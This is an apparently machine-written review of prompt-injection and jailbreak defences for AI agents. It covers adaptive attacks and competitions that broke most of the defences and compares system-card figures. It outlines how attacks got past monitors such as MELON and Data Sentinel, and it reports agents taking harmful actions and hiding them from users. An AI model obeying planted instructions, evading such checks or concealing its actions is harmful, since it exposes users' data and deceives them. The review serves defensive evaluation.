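For images, an algorithm can usually produce a strong attack with little computation. Text is harder to attack automatically, because it consists of separate words and a small change in wording can have a large, unpredictable effect. GCG, the best-known gradient method for text, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise a string of about 20 word fragments. Many developers of language-model defences have therefore tested them with fixed lists of old attacks, or with a standard algorithm that they did not adapt to the defence.

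### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published their re-test of twelve defences in October 2025, and it became a USENIX Security 2026 paper. They chose the defences to cover a wide range of techniques rather than sampling at random. Ten are meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks. Three add or rewrite prompts, three train the model, four filter text, and two run a check whose details the attacker is not supposed to know.

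All the attackers worked in a loop: propose a text, see how the defended system responds, keep the most promising attempts and revise them. The researchers used four methods:

- Gradient attacks use the model's internals to choose which pieces of text to replace. The researchers tried this on only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model to write better attempts. It had five tries per session and 32 sessions for each case.
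- Automated search has a language model rewrite earlier attempts, guided by the agent's responses and by scores from a second model. It had up to 800 queries per case.
- Human attackers, more than 500 of them, entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, the researchers picked the attack methods they thought most likely to work. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because the attacking models sometimes got a high score without breaking the defence.

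Automated search succeeded far more often than static attacks. MetaSecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama model trained to ignore planted instructions, and its developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks. Search raised this to 96%. It also succeeded over 95% of the time against Spotlighting, which marks which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Static attacks had succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time. Attack success rates reached 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, the two jailbreak defences. StruQ, another trained model, failed in every case tested.

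PIGuard, a filter, did best at 71%. Attacks often got past the filters by looking like office procedure, with no obvious attempt to override the user.

The hidden checks also failed. MELON runs the agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls, the untrusted text must have caused them, so MELON raises an alarm. The attacker therefore needs a text that misleads the agent only in the real run. Search found such texts in 76% of cases with no information about the defence, and in 95% with its full design. Data Sentinel tests whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the untrusted text. The attacker got around this test by redefining the user's task instead of openly replacing it.

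### What the defences still changed

MetaSecAlign may still be useful despite the jump from 2% to 96%, because the attacker in the second test adapts and gets up to 800 tries instead of one. The fairer comparison is with an undefended model facing the same search, which Nasr and colleagues include in an appendix. The table shows their results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 80 AgentDojo cases. Useful work is the share of ordinary tasks completed, measured on the whole benchmark.

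| Defence | Static attack | Automated search | Median queries to first success | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
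| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The prompting defences made almost no difference on this model. PIGuard stopped search in 29% of cases and more than tripled the median number of queries, but it also nearly halved the agent's useful work. MELON stopped every static attack but only about one in nine adaptive ones. The median query count leaves out cases where search never succeeded, so it understates how much extra effort the better defences demand from an attacker.

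Search attacks succeeded in 96% of cases against MetaSecAlign, compared with 100% against its baseline, an ordinary Llama model of the same size. The median number of queries was 37 for MetaSecAlign and 14 for the baseline. MetaSecAlign also completed more ordinary tasks, 73% compared with 57%. It would therefore be a reasonable choice over the ordinary model, but it does not make planted instructions safe to read.

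Static attacks never succeeded on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a static test could not have shown whether any defence helped. Search succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences don't improve robustness, but Spotlighting, a prompting defence, lowered the success rate here by 28 percentage points. This drop may be due to chance, since the search varied a lot between runs and Spotlighting had no such effect on the other three models, but repeating the runs would settle the question.

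The researchers warn against ranking all twelve defences by these rates, because they followed each defence's original test where they could, and those tests differ. The AgentDojo results are easier to compare because they share the same cases. The researchers also deliberately gave their attackers large budgets and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break, so the query counts are only a rough guide to that difficulty. Against the filters, for example, the search had access to the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger who emails an agent would rarely get that feedback or dozens of tries at one inbox, but could practise on a copy of the same product.

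### People against automated search

Human attackers and an automated search both tried to break the same 29 combinations of task, defence and model. The search broke 69% of them, and people collectively broke all 29. But the human result pools everyone's efforts, while the search had only one run per combination. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best broke 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, and much stronger models have come out since, so people may no longer have the advantage.

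The competition also provides limited evidence of how much work a defence creates for attackers. For each of five defences, the organisers ran the same task with and without it, and didn't tell participants which was which. With MELON, the share of submissions that succeeded was lower on five of six models. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, it fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. But with PromptGuard, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8% on one model. A filter is unlikely to help attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part and what they had already learned. The same factors could partly explain MELON's apparent benefit.

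### Earlier re-tests

Other researchers had already reached similar conclusions with smaller tests. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, bypassed all eight defences they tried and succeeded more than half the time against each. They note that these rates were higher than those for the undefended agents. This doesn't show that the defences made the agents more vulnerable, because the undefended rates presumably come from ordinary attacks. An attacker who optimised against the undefended agents might have succeeded even more often.

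*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) includes undefended baselines for StruQ and its successor SecAlign. Both methods train a model to treat specially marked text as data and ignore instructions in it. In most of the original tests, the attacker's only goal was to make the model print one fixed word. Jia and colleagues used many goals from two sets of questions. The table gives the attack success rate on each set, from 0 (never worked) to 1 (always worked).

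| Attack | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 0.52 and 0.46 | 0.03 and 0.10 | 0.06 and 0.14 |
| Hand-written, adapted to the defence | 0.31 and 0.24 | 0.09 and 0.16 | 0.04 and 0.13 |
| Gradient search | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.80 and 0.88 | 0.24 and 0.72 |
| Gradient search, adapted to the defence | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.46 and 0.88 |

Both defences stop most hand-written attacks, even adapted ones. Gradient search succeeds much more often, especially when it imitates the markers that the defences rely on. SecAlign kept some of its advantage against this imitation, at least on one set of questions. The gradient results come from only 50 and 25 cases because the attack takes so much computing.

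The defended models also did worse on ordinary questions in the re-test. The undefended model scored 0.65 and 0.45, compared with 0.54 and 0.35 for StruQ and 0.48 and 0.34 for SecAlign. The developers had compared their models' answers with those of a much older model and found little loss. When Jia and colleagues compared them directly with the undefended model's answers, a judging model picked StruQ's answers only 22% of the time and SecAlign's 36%.

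*StruQ* (2024) reported that its training cut the success rate of gradient search from 97% to 58%, and acknowledged that the model was not immune. *SecAlign* (2024) made bolder claims. It reported cutting the attack success rate that remained under StruQ by a factor of more than four, and took this as a hint that models secure against prompt injection might be possible.

How secure the SecAlign defence looks depends heavily on the attacker. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) found that standard gradient search succeeded 6% of the time against one SecAlign model. An attacker who could also use versions of the model saved during training succeeded up to 96% of the time on models with this defence. Few real attackers would have those versions, so the 96% figure is better evidence that the weakness exists than that an outsider could find it. Narisetty and colleagues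 report that another attack, from *May I have your Attention?* (2025), broke StruQ, SecAlign and a successor up to 85–95% of the time.

Jia and colleagues had less evidence about Instruction Hierarchy, which trains a model to give its developer's instructions priority over text it reads. OpenAI had built it into GPT-4o mini, and hand-written attacks scored 0.68 and 0.75 on that model, so the training left a large weakness. But they had no version of the model without the training to test, so they couldn't tell whether it had helped.

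They also tested two detectors. PromptGuard caught every planted instruction but also flagged 84–89% of harmless texts. When Nasr and colleagues tested PromptGuard on AgentDojo, probably in a later version, it blocked very little, whether malicious or harmless. A developer who saw only one of these tests would have badly mispredicted the other. The second detector, Attention Tracker, had no false alarms and missed no attacks on one question set, but missed 69% on the other. Adapted attacks got past it 96–100% of the time.

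### Static and adaptive results on small models

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between static and adaptive attacks for seven defences, all of which Nasr and colleagues had also tested. It compared the most successful static attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive attacks. On another small model, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks.

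The true gap could be smaller, because the two rates come from different cases. The researchers ran static attacks on 420 cases but, to save computing, ran adaptive attacks on only 40, which they had selected as vulnerable. Static attacks might also have succeeded more often on those 40 than on the 420.

Even with this help, the adaptive attacks were far less successful than those of Nasr and colleagues. They succeeded at most 50% of the time against MetaSecAlign, PIGuard and MELON. The lower rates don't show that the defences had improved, because a small model may be too weak to carry out some of the attacker's goals, and the attackers also differed.

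He and colleagues propose their own defence, RETA, which trains a model to check whether each action follows from the user's request. On average, six kinds of adaptive attack succeeded against it 2.9% of the time on one model and 3.8% on the other. The developers ran these tests themselves, but they did include attackers who could respond to the defence. Most of the older defences were published without that kind of test.

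### A filter with no recorded leaks

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reports a defence that never failed. Most of the researchers work for a company that sells security testing. They put three secrets in a chatbot's instructions and had another model try to extract them, with ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds. The attacker was the user, so these were not indirect prompt injections, but the study tested some of the same defences.

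After 25 rounds, the attacker had not extracted all three secrets from any of the defences. With more rounds, it extracted all three from every defence that screened its messages or relied on prompting. Screening failed after 39 rounds, for example, and placing security rules at both ends of the prompt failed after 277. The only defence that held was output filtering, in which ordinary code blocked any answer containing text from the secret instructions. The researchers recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks on it. They describe these as six runs of 5,000, which would total 30,000, so 15,000 may be the figure for each of the two configurations they ran.

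This perfect score was almost guaranteed, because the filter and the scoring software both looked for exact pieces of the secret text. If the model reworded a secret, encoded it or spelled it out letter by letter, the filter could let it through and the scoring software would count no leak. This is close to the extreme case Rando and colleagues described, in which a defence and its test share the same grader. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both checks miss such answers, but still conclude that output filtering works. The result shows that the filter blocks exact copies, which is useful. To know whether any disguised secrets got out, someone would have to search the delivered answers for them.

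When they combined every defence except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but never enough to be scored as one of the secrets. The scorer could have missed disguised secrets here too. Still, this result deserves more attention than it got, because the combination resisted for far longer than any of its parts did alone. That doesn't fit well with the conclusion that every defence relying on the model eventually broke.

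### Progent

The Progent paper reports that its rule-checker for tool calls cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues independently re-tested Progent on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and repeated the experiment three times. On average, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it.

The researchers then wrote an attack for Progent's weakest point. Ordinary code enforces the rules, but a language model writes them and can loosen them as the agent works. The researchers presented the malicious action as a routine, approved step, hoping this model would permit it. The attack success rate fell further, to 2.6%. They suspect that the gentler wording was less persuasive to the agent, and that this outweighed any benefit from loosening the rules. They accept that the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

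| AgentDojo setting | Attack success: no defence | Progent | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack: no defence | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |

The workspace cases lower all the averages because attacks never worked there, even without the defence. Excluding those cases, Progent reduced attack success from about 39% to 6%, and to 4% under the adaptive attack. The banking result is the most encouraging, since attack success fell by nine tenths and the agent completed just as many tasks. In the Slack setting, the agent completed less than half as much useful work, so some attacks may have failed because it was getting less done. Progent also required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

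A failed hand-written attack proves little about a defence. Against SecAlign, a hand-written adaptive attack succeeded only 4% and 13% of the time, but gradient search using the same idea reached 46% and 88%. The 2.6% success rate in the Progent experiment is similarly low, and the experiment doesn't show what an optimised attack would achieve. Progent's developers tried several adaptive attacks of their own on a stronger model, GPT-4o, with success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. The agreement is reassuring, but Progent's developers were testing their own defence and Narisetty and colleagues' company builds products on this kind of defence, so neither group is entirely disinterested.

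Progent did much worse in a later test. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) adapted it to an agent that works through a command line. On five models, they found no measurable fall in attack success. On one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attack success rate rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. Useful work fell by about two thirds or more on three of the four models for which they measured it.

They rightly limit this conclusion to their own adaptation, because Progent's rules suit an agent with separate tools for reading and sending mail, whereas a single command line can do almost anything. The scoring may also have been unfair to Progent. A language model judged whether the planted text had influenced the agent's actions or decisions, so it could still count an attack as a success when a rule protected the user by blocking the harmful command at the last moment. That would explain a lack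 of improvement, but not the rise on Claude.

In the same study, MetaSecAlign reduced attack success from 25.8% to 11.5% on a small Llama model and from 29.6% to 7.8% on a larger one. Anyone who read only this study would choose MetaSecAlign over Progent, but the adaptive tests alone would probably lead them to choose Progent. The attacks in *INFUSE* were fixed in advance, so its results are better evidence about careless attackers than about determined ones.

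### CaMeL

Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences, but these did not include CaMeL, which separates planning from the reading of untrusted text. They left out designs of this type because the agent chooses its actions before it sees the attacker's text, so their attacks were bound to fail in most of the selected cases. They also say that such designs suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce useful work. Both points are fair, but the omission matters when people cite the study as proof that no defence works, because it covered only defences that let the attacker's text influence the agent's next action.

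CaMeL's developers had looked for weaknesses themselves and, according to Narisetty and colleagues, demonstrated two ways for information to leak indirectly, one of which involved triggering an error at a moment that revealed information. *The LLMbda Calculus* discusses the only two injections counted as successful in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the user had asked the agent to follow a document's instructions, which the developers considered outside their threat model. The other was wrongly scored as a success because an agent quoted a hotel review.

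*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also includes new runs of CaMeL. With its security policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but lost much of its usefulness. With the policies off, most attacks got through in some groups of cases, including 138 of 141 on one model. In two cases, the user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the planning model wrote a program that would carry out whatever the file contained. The separation between the two models therefore isn't enough by itself, and much of the protection comes from the policies.

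Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, tested less familiar injections by rewriting 40 AgentDojo cases. The new planted text stayed on the user's topic, took effect only under a certain condition, and was meant to change what the agent wrote or the details of an action, not which tool it chose. Without a defence, seven of the rewritten attacks worked on the recent OpenAI model they tested, compared with none of the originals. One rewritten attack got past CaMeL and eight got past MELON, while a detector and a model that removes suspicious text each let three through.

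CaMeL had the fewest failures, but it completed only 27.5% of the users' tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a model to remove suspicious text, completed 90%. On these numbers, many developers would prefer PromptArmor, as its two extra failures in 40 could easily be chance. However, Chang and colleagues did not optimise their attacks against each defence. PromptArmor relies on a model's judgement, as the broken filters did, so it is more at risk than CaMeL from attacks optimised against it.

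Part of CaMeL's design has also worked well in another study. *The Framing Gap* (2026) describes attacks that disguise an attempt to leak a secret as a normal part of the task. They succeeded 32.5% of the time against a small model with SecAlign, but a simplified version of CaMeL's split between planning and reading stopped them. The model that read the attacker's text had no access to the secret, so it could not leak it however the attack was disguised.

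The separation can fail when several agents work together. In an example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, one agent reads a planted instruction in a database and passes the text to another agent. The second agent receives it as a request, so its planning model reads the attacker's words directly. CaMeL still protects the agents that recognise the text as untrusted data, but it can protect the others only if that label is passed along with the text.

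A defence can also have a low attack success rate because it blocks too much. *AgentDyn* contains harder, less predictable tasks than AgentDojo, and most of the defences it tested on GPT-4o had very low attack success rates because they also stopped legitimate actions. Narisetty and colleagues note that the re-tests in *AgentDyn* included Progent and CaMeL, and that both had trouble with rules that didn't suit the task.

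### Which kinds have survived

The table shows that the defences that held up have mostly faced weaker attackers than those that failed. The percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

| Kind of defence | Hardest test described here | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra prompting | Automated search and human attackers | Search succeeded in 95% or more of cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
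| Training the model | Gradient, learned, automated and human attacks | MetaSecAlign 96%; StruQ failed in every case |
| Filtering untrusted text | Search that could see the filter's score; human attackers | 71–94% on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Hidden checks | Search with full knowledge of the design | 95% against MELON |
| Exact-match output filter | A model with 5,000 attempts per run | No recorded leaks, but the scorer had the filter's blind spots |
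| Progent's rules on tool calls | Hand-written adaptive attacks | 2.6% on one small model |
| CaMeL | New types of injection, not optimised against it | One success in 40, with many tasks left undone |

The failed defences all depend on a model to recognise or resist malicious text. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, and SecAlign and MetaSecAlign clearly reduced the success of attacks not optimised against them. But repeated tests by separate groups have shown that a determined attacker can usually find wording that works, so a developer should not rely on any of these defences alone to stop a stranger's email from exposing a confidential file.

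Enforcement outside the model should do better, because wording alone can't get past correct code and rules. An attacker would have to use allowed actions or corrupt the rules. Narisetty and colleagues say the obvious next experiment is an attack that uses only allowed actions. Until someone runs strong attacks of that kind, the evidence for Progent and CaMeL is promising but much more limited than the evidence against the other defences.

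## Evidence from competitions, developers and deployed systems

Researchers have mostly re-tested defences whose designs are public. Deployed agents often have other protections, which outsiders learn about from public competitions, developers' own tests and security incidents. This evidence covers newer models and far more attackers than most academic papers. It is also selective, because competitions pay for successful attacks, developers choose which results to publish, and users seldom hear about failed attacks.

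### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, runs competitions in which members of the public attack AI agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one from March and April 2025, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later one. The UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored both competitions.

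| | Spring 2025 competition | Later competition |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The models, the scenarios and the definition of success all changed, so the similar success rates don't show that agents stayed equally vulnerable. In the 2025 competition, an attack succeeded if it made the agent break its rules. Contestants could type requests to the agent directly or plant instructions in something it read. Planted instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct requests in 5.7%. These rates are per session, and a session could presumably include several attempts.

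The later competition allowed only planted instructions. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and also hid it from the user in its final answer, so the published success rates are lower than the rates of harm. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but hid it in only about half of those, giving it a published rate of 8.5%, the highest of the 13 models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest at 0.5%, though it and similarly robust models took the harmful action in 1–3% of attempts. Concealment makes an attack worse because users can't respond to what they don't notice, but telling the user doesn't recover a contract that has already left the drive.

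Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. The organisers had also asked developers to switch off any filters around their models. But the rates are averages that include beginners' attempts and quick experiments, so they are not an upper bound for a skilled attacker. When the organisers later reran 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one of the models, the success rate rose from 8.5% to 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.5% to 2.5% against Opus 4.5. One template, with only small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

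The competition platform also logged failed attempts, which most attack papers leave out. After about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, contestants had broken it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. The other 24 are evidence of resistance, though nobody knows how many of the failed attempts were serious. Contestants had little reason to persist with a scenario that seemed hopeless. In 2025, the prizes rewarded the number of successful attacks, speed, and being the first to break a model. The competition run by Nasr and colleagues also paid for successful attacks, with an extra $200 for the shortest one on each challenge. None of these prizes rewarded showing that a model held up.

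Anthropic proposed the later competition, and its models did best in it. The organisers hid the models' names from contestants, so the result is unlikely to reflect contestants' wish to embarrass particular companies. But it doesn't show what made Anthropic's models robust. It also doesn't show how much Meta's SecAlign-70B gained from its training against prompt injections, because the competition didn't include a version of that model without the training.

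### Claude Opus 4.5 and repeated attempts

Opus 4.5 did much worse in another Gray Swan test, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. Accounts of the test differ. The Decoder's news report, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, describes a benchmark of "very strong" attacks, with success rates against some rival models reaching 92%. Narisetty and colleagues say the figures come from coding tasks attacked by Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker.

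If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after ten attempts (1 − 0.953^10) and 99% after 100 (1 − 0.953^100). The measured rate is slightly lower than this at ten attempts and 36 percentage points lower at 100.

The likeliest explanation is that some test cases are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks never work in 37% of cases and have a 7.5% chance per attempt in the other 63%:

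- With one attempt, the average success rate is 63% × 7.5%, or 4.7%.
- With ten attempts, the attacker breaks 54% of the vulnerable cases, or 34% of all cases.
- With 100 attempts, the attacker breaks nearly all the vulnerable cases, or 63% of all cases.

This invented split matches the published figures almost exactly. Other mixtures of easy and hard cases would also produce a slower rise than identical cases would, because the attacker breaks the easy ones early and is left with the hard ones.

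The match doesn't prove that 37% of the cases were immune. If each attempt on a case had a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, all 100 attempts would fail 99% of the time. The attacker's attempts may also have resembled one another, in which case another attempt after several failures would add little to the chance of success. But if the cases differ this much, the 4.7% average is a poor guide to any particular user's risk. An attacker with 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed against a user with a vulnerable task, while a user with a resistant task might be safe. A developer who knew which tasks were vulnerable could restrict the agent's tools for those.

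Some of the variation comes from how the agent works, so an average across settings can misrepresent each of them. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attacks on the next model, Opus 4.6, never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

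### What newer system cards disclose

VentureBeat's headline named Anthropic as the only developer publishing such numbers. They appear in system cards, the reports developers release on a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, includes a replay of 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. The attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. The most resistant model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% with 15 attempts, and most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%.

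This is a large lead, and Gray Swan ran the test, but it doesn't show how Fable 5.1 would fare against attacks written for it. Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on several of the models in its competitions. Anthropic leaves the competition models out of the comparison, explaining that they tend to score worse because contestants wrote many of the attacks specifically for them. That makes the comparison fairer, but it means the remaining models are all tested on attacks written for other models.

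Scores can also change when the test changes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave an attack success rate of 2.0% with 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model. By then, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and had started counting cases in which a safeguard passed the request to an older model. A reader who saw only the two percentages might think Opus 5 had become less secure.

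Even a very low attack success rate can matter if an attacker has many targets. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. If the agent reading each inbox had an independent 0.1% chance of obeying the email, the attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

The September card also includes a harder test of coding agents. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios against the newer models. Anthropic reports the results with and without its "probes", which check tool output and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. The table shows results with extended reasoning switched on.

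| Model | Successful attempts: no probes | With probes | Scenarios broken: no probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The probes clearly helped Fable 5.1, but how much depends on the measure. They stopped 78% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but reduced the number of scenarios that Shade broke at least once by only 42%. The 78% figure is more relevant to a user who might receive one malicious file, and the 42% figure to a company with a persistent attacker. An attacker trained against the probes might do better than Shade did. Anthropic's table also omits how many harmless files the probes flagged, so a developer can't tell from it how much useful work they would lose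 in exchange for the extra security.

Fable 5.1 did much worse here than Sonnet 5, although it had the best score on the competition attacks. The reason seems to be a separate safeguard against misuse for hacking, which passes suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses in Fable 5.1's test, and attacks succeeded in 9.77% of those cases. None succeeded in the 369 cases that Fable 5.1 handled itself. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put Fable 5.1's true attack success rate below about 0.8% for requests that don't trigger the safeguard.

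A safeguard against one danger may therefore have left the agent more exposed to another. This didn't happen with the competition attacks, where success rates were about the same whichever model answered. Anthropic says it is working on how its safeguards interact. It released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, so the September figures describe an older model.

Anthropic considers the Shade test harsher than real use, because real attackers usually don't know the agent's exact setup and they risk detection each time they try. This argument is less convincing for a widely sold product, because an attacker can practise on it unnoticed. Gray Swan has trained a stronger version of Shade, and Anthropic says it produces high attack success rates and will become Anthropic's main coding test. Future models may therefore score worse without being any less secure.

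### Safeguards in the browser

Anthropic has also published results from testing browser agents against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded with no safeguards, 7.6% with the company's old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The difference between no safeguards and the old ones is small enough that it could be due to chance. For Sonnet 4.5, the old safeguards lowered the rate from 13.8% to 10.8%, and the improved ones lowered it to 1.9%.

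Without the 8.0% baseline, the 7.6% result would have made the old safeguards look effective. Anthropic published this disappointing result alongside a much better one. Developers have less reason to publish a disappointing result when they have no replacement to announce.

Attacks on Opus 5 later failed in all 129 browser scenarios, which led The Decoder to suggest that prompt injection might be solved for browsers. By the rule of three, zero successes in 129 independent scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%. For the September card, at least, Anthropic used browser attacks first developed on an older model, Opus 4.7. Zero successes on such a test would show only that the new model resists old attacks. OpenAI has called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to Narisetty and colleagues.

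### Why working defences leave little public trace

Companies have good reasons to keep their protections secret, since a detailed description could help attackers and competitors, and a vague one wouldn't help other researchers. This secrecy may hide many good defences, as Zhang argues, but it also hides protections that don't work. Anthropic's old browser safeguards were part of a real product, and outsiders could not have known how little they protected Opus 4.5 until the company published the comparison.

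Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, add to the bias. Somebody who spends a week failing to make an email agent forward a contract usually earns nothing and has little reason to report the failure. The company gets a list of successful attacks but no record of the effort behind them. Five reports in a year might come from ten attempts or from 50,000. If only one report arrives in the year after the company adds a filter, the filter may be working, or the testers may have moved to a programme that pays better.

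Even successful attacks may stay private. After their competition, Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer the attacks on its own models and gave the full data to government institutes in the UK and the US. They published only 95 attacks, all on the open model Qwen, and chose ones that had not worked on any closed model. This makes it harder for criminals to copy the best attacks. But a researcher who tests a new filter on the published attacks is using an unusually weak set, and even a perfect score would be little evidence that the filter stops the attacks that broke the leading models.

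Claims about a deployed product can also be hard for outsiders to settle. SecurityWeek reported that a researcher publicly claimed to have bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic examined the examples and said that some had not come from the model and that the others contained only general information that was already public. It also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content. The company may well be right, but the usage records are private, so outsiders could examine the researcher's claim more easily than Anthropic's answer.

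### Evidence from real use

Companies sometimes publish figures from real use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards against misuse were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. This figure indicates how often the safeguards interrupt people, but not how many attacks they stop. If the safeguards were triggered in 4% of sessions and one session in a thousand involved real misuse, at least 39 of every 40 interrupted sessions would be harmless. If one session in 30 involved misuse, most of the interruptions could be justified. Someone would have to check a random sample of the sessions that triggered the safeguards to find out how many involved misuse.

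The 5% also concerns users who might misuse the model, not strangers who plant instructions in email. A similar count for injections would be valuable. A company could learn from its logs how often strangers try to hijack its agents, what they want, and whether they change their methods after a failure. Laboratory tests can't provide this, because the testers decide how often to attack and what to aim for. But a company can only count the attacks it notices. An attack that gets past the filter and leaves the user with a normal-looking summary may never be counted.

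This makes it difficult to judge a filter by comparing incidents before and after its introduction. Suppose a company knows of 12 stolen contracts in the month before it adds a filter and three in the month after. The filter may have prevented some thefts, but the company may also have updated the model that month, or the attackers may have moved to another product or found a way to steal contracts that nobody has noticed yet. Known incidents could even rise after the company adds an effective filter, if it also gets better at detecting attacks.

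A company could rule out several of these explanations by switching the filter on for a random half of its users, so that both halves had the same model and faced the same attackers during the same period. It would have to leave the other half without the filter, and it would need a huge number of users if successful attacks are rare. Suppose one user in 100,000 loses a contract each month without the filter. With a million users, the company would expect five losses in the half without the filter and, if the filter prevented 80% of losses, about one in the other half. Six losses would split at least that unevenly 22% of the time even if the filter did nothing. The company would learn more from a controlled test with thousands of planted messages, and could use its incident records to make those messages resemble the ones real attackers send.

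## Measuring how much a defence changes

A controlled test of a filter measures the attack success rate without the filter and with it. The defence delta is the change in that rate, along with the changes in useful work and cost. It includes useful work because a filter that blocked every email would stop every attack but leave the agent useless. Some researchers already report most of these numbers. *ARGUS* (2026), for example, compares defences for agents on attack success, completed tasks, refusals and the amount of text the models process.

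### The numbers in a defence delta

Suppose a company tests an email filter on 200 cases, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal. It runs every case with and without the filter, first using a static attack set and then an adaptive attacker. In the table of invented results, *U* is the undefended attack success rate and *D* is the defended rate.

| Measure | Calculation | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks |
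|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended attack success | *U* | 40% | 60% |
| Residual attack success | *D* | 5% | 25% |
| Absolute reduction | *U* − *D* | 35 points | 35 points |
| Relative reduction | (*U* − *D*)/*U* | 87.5% | 58.3% |

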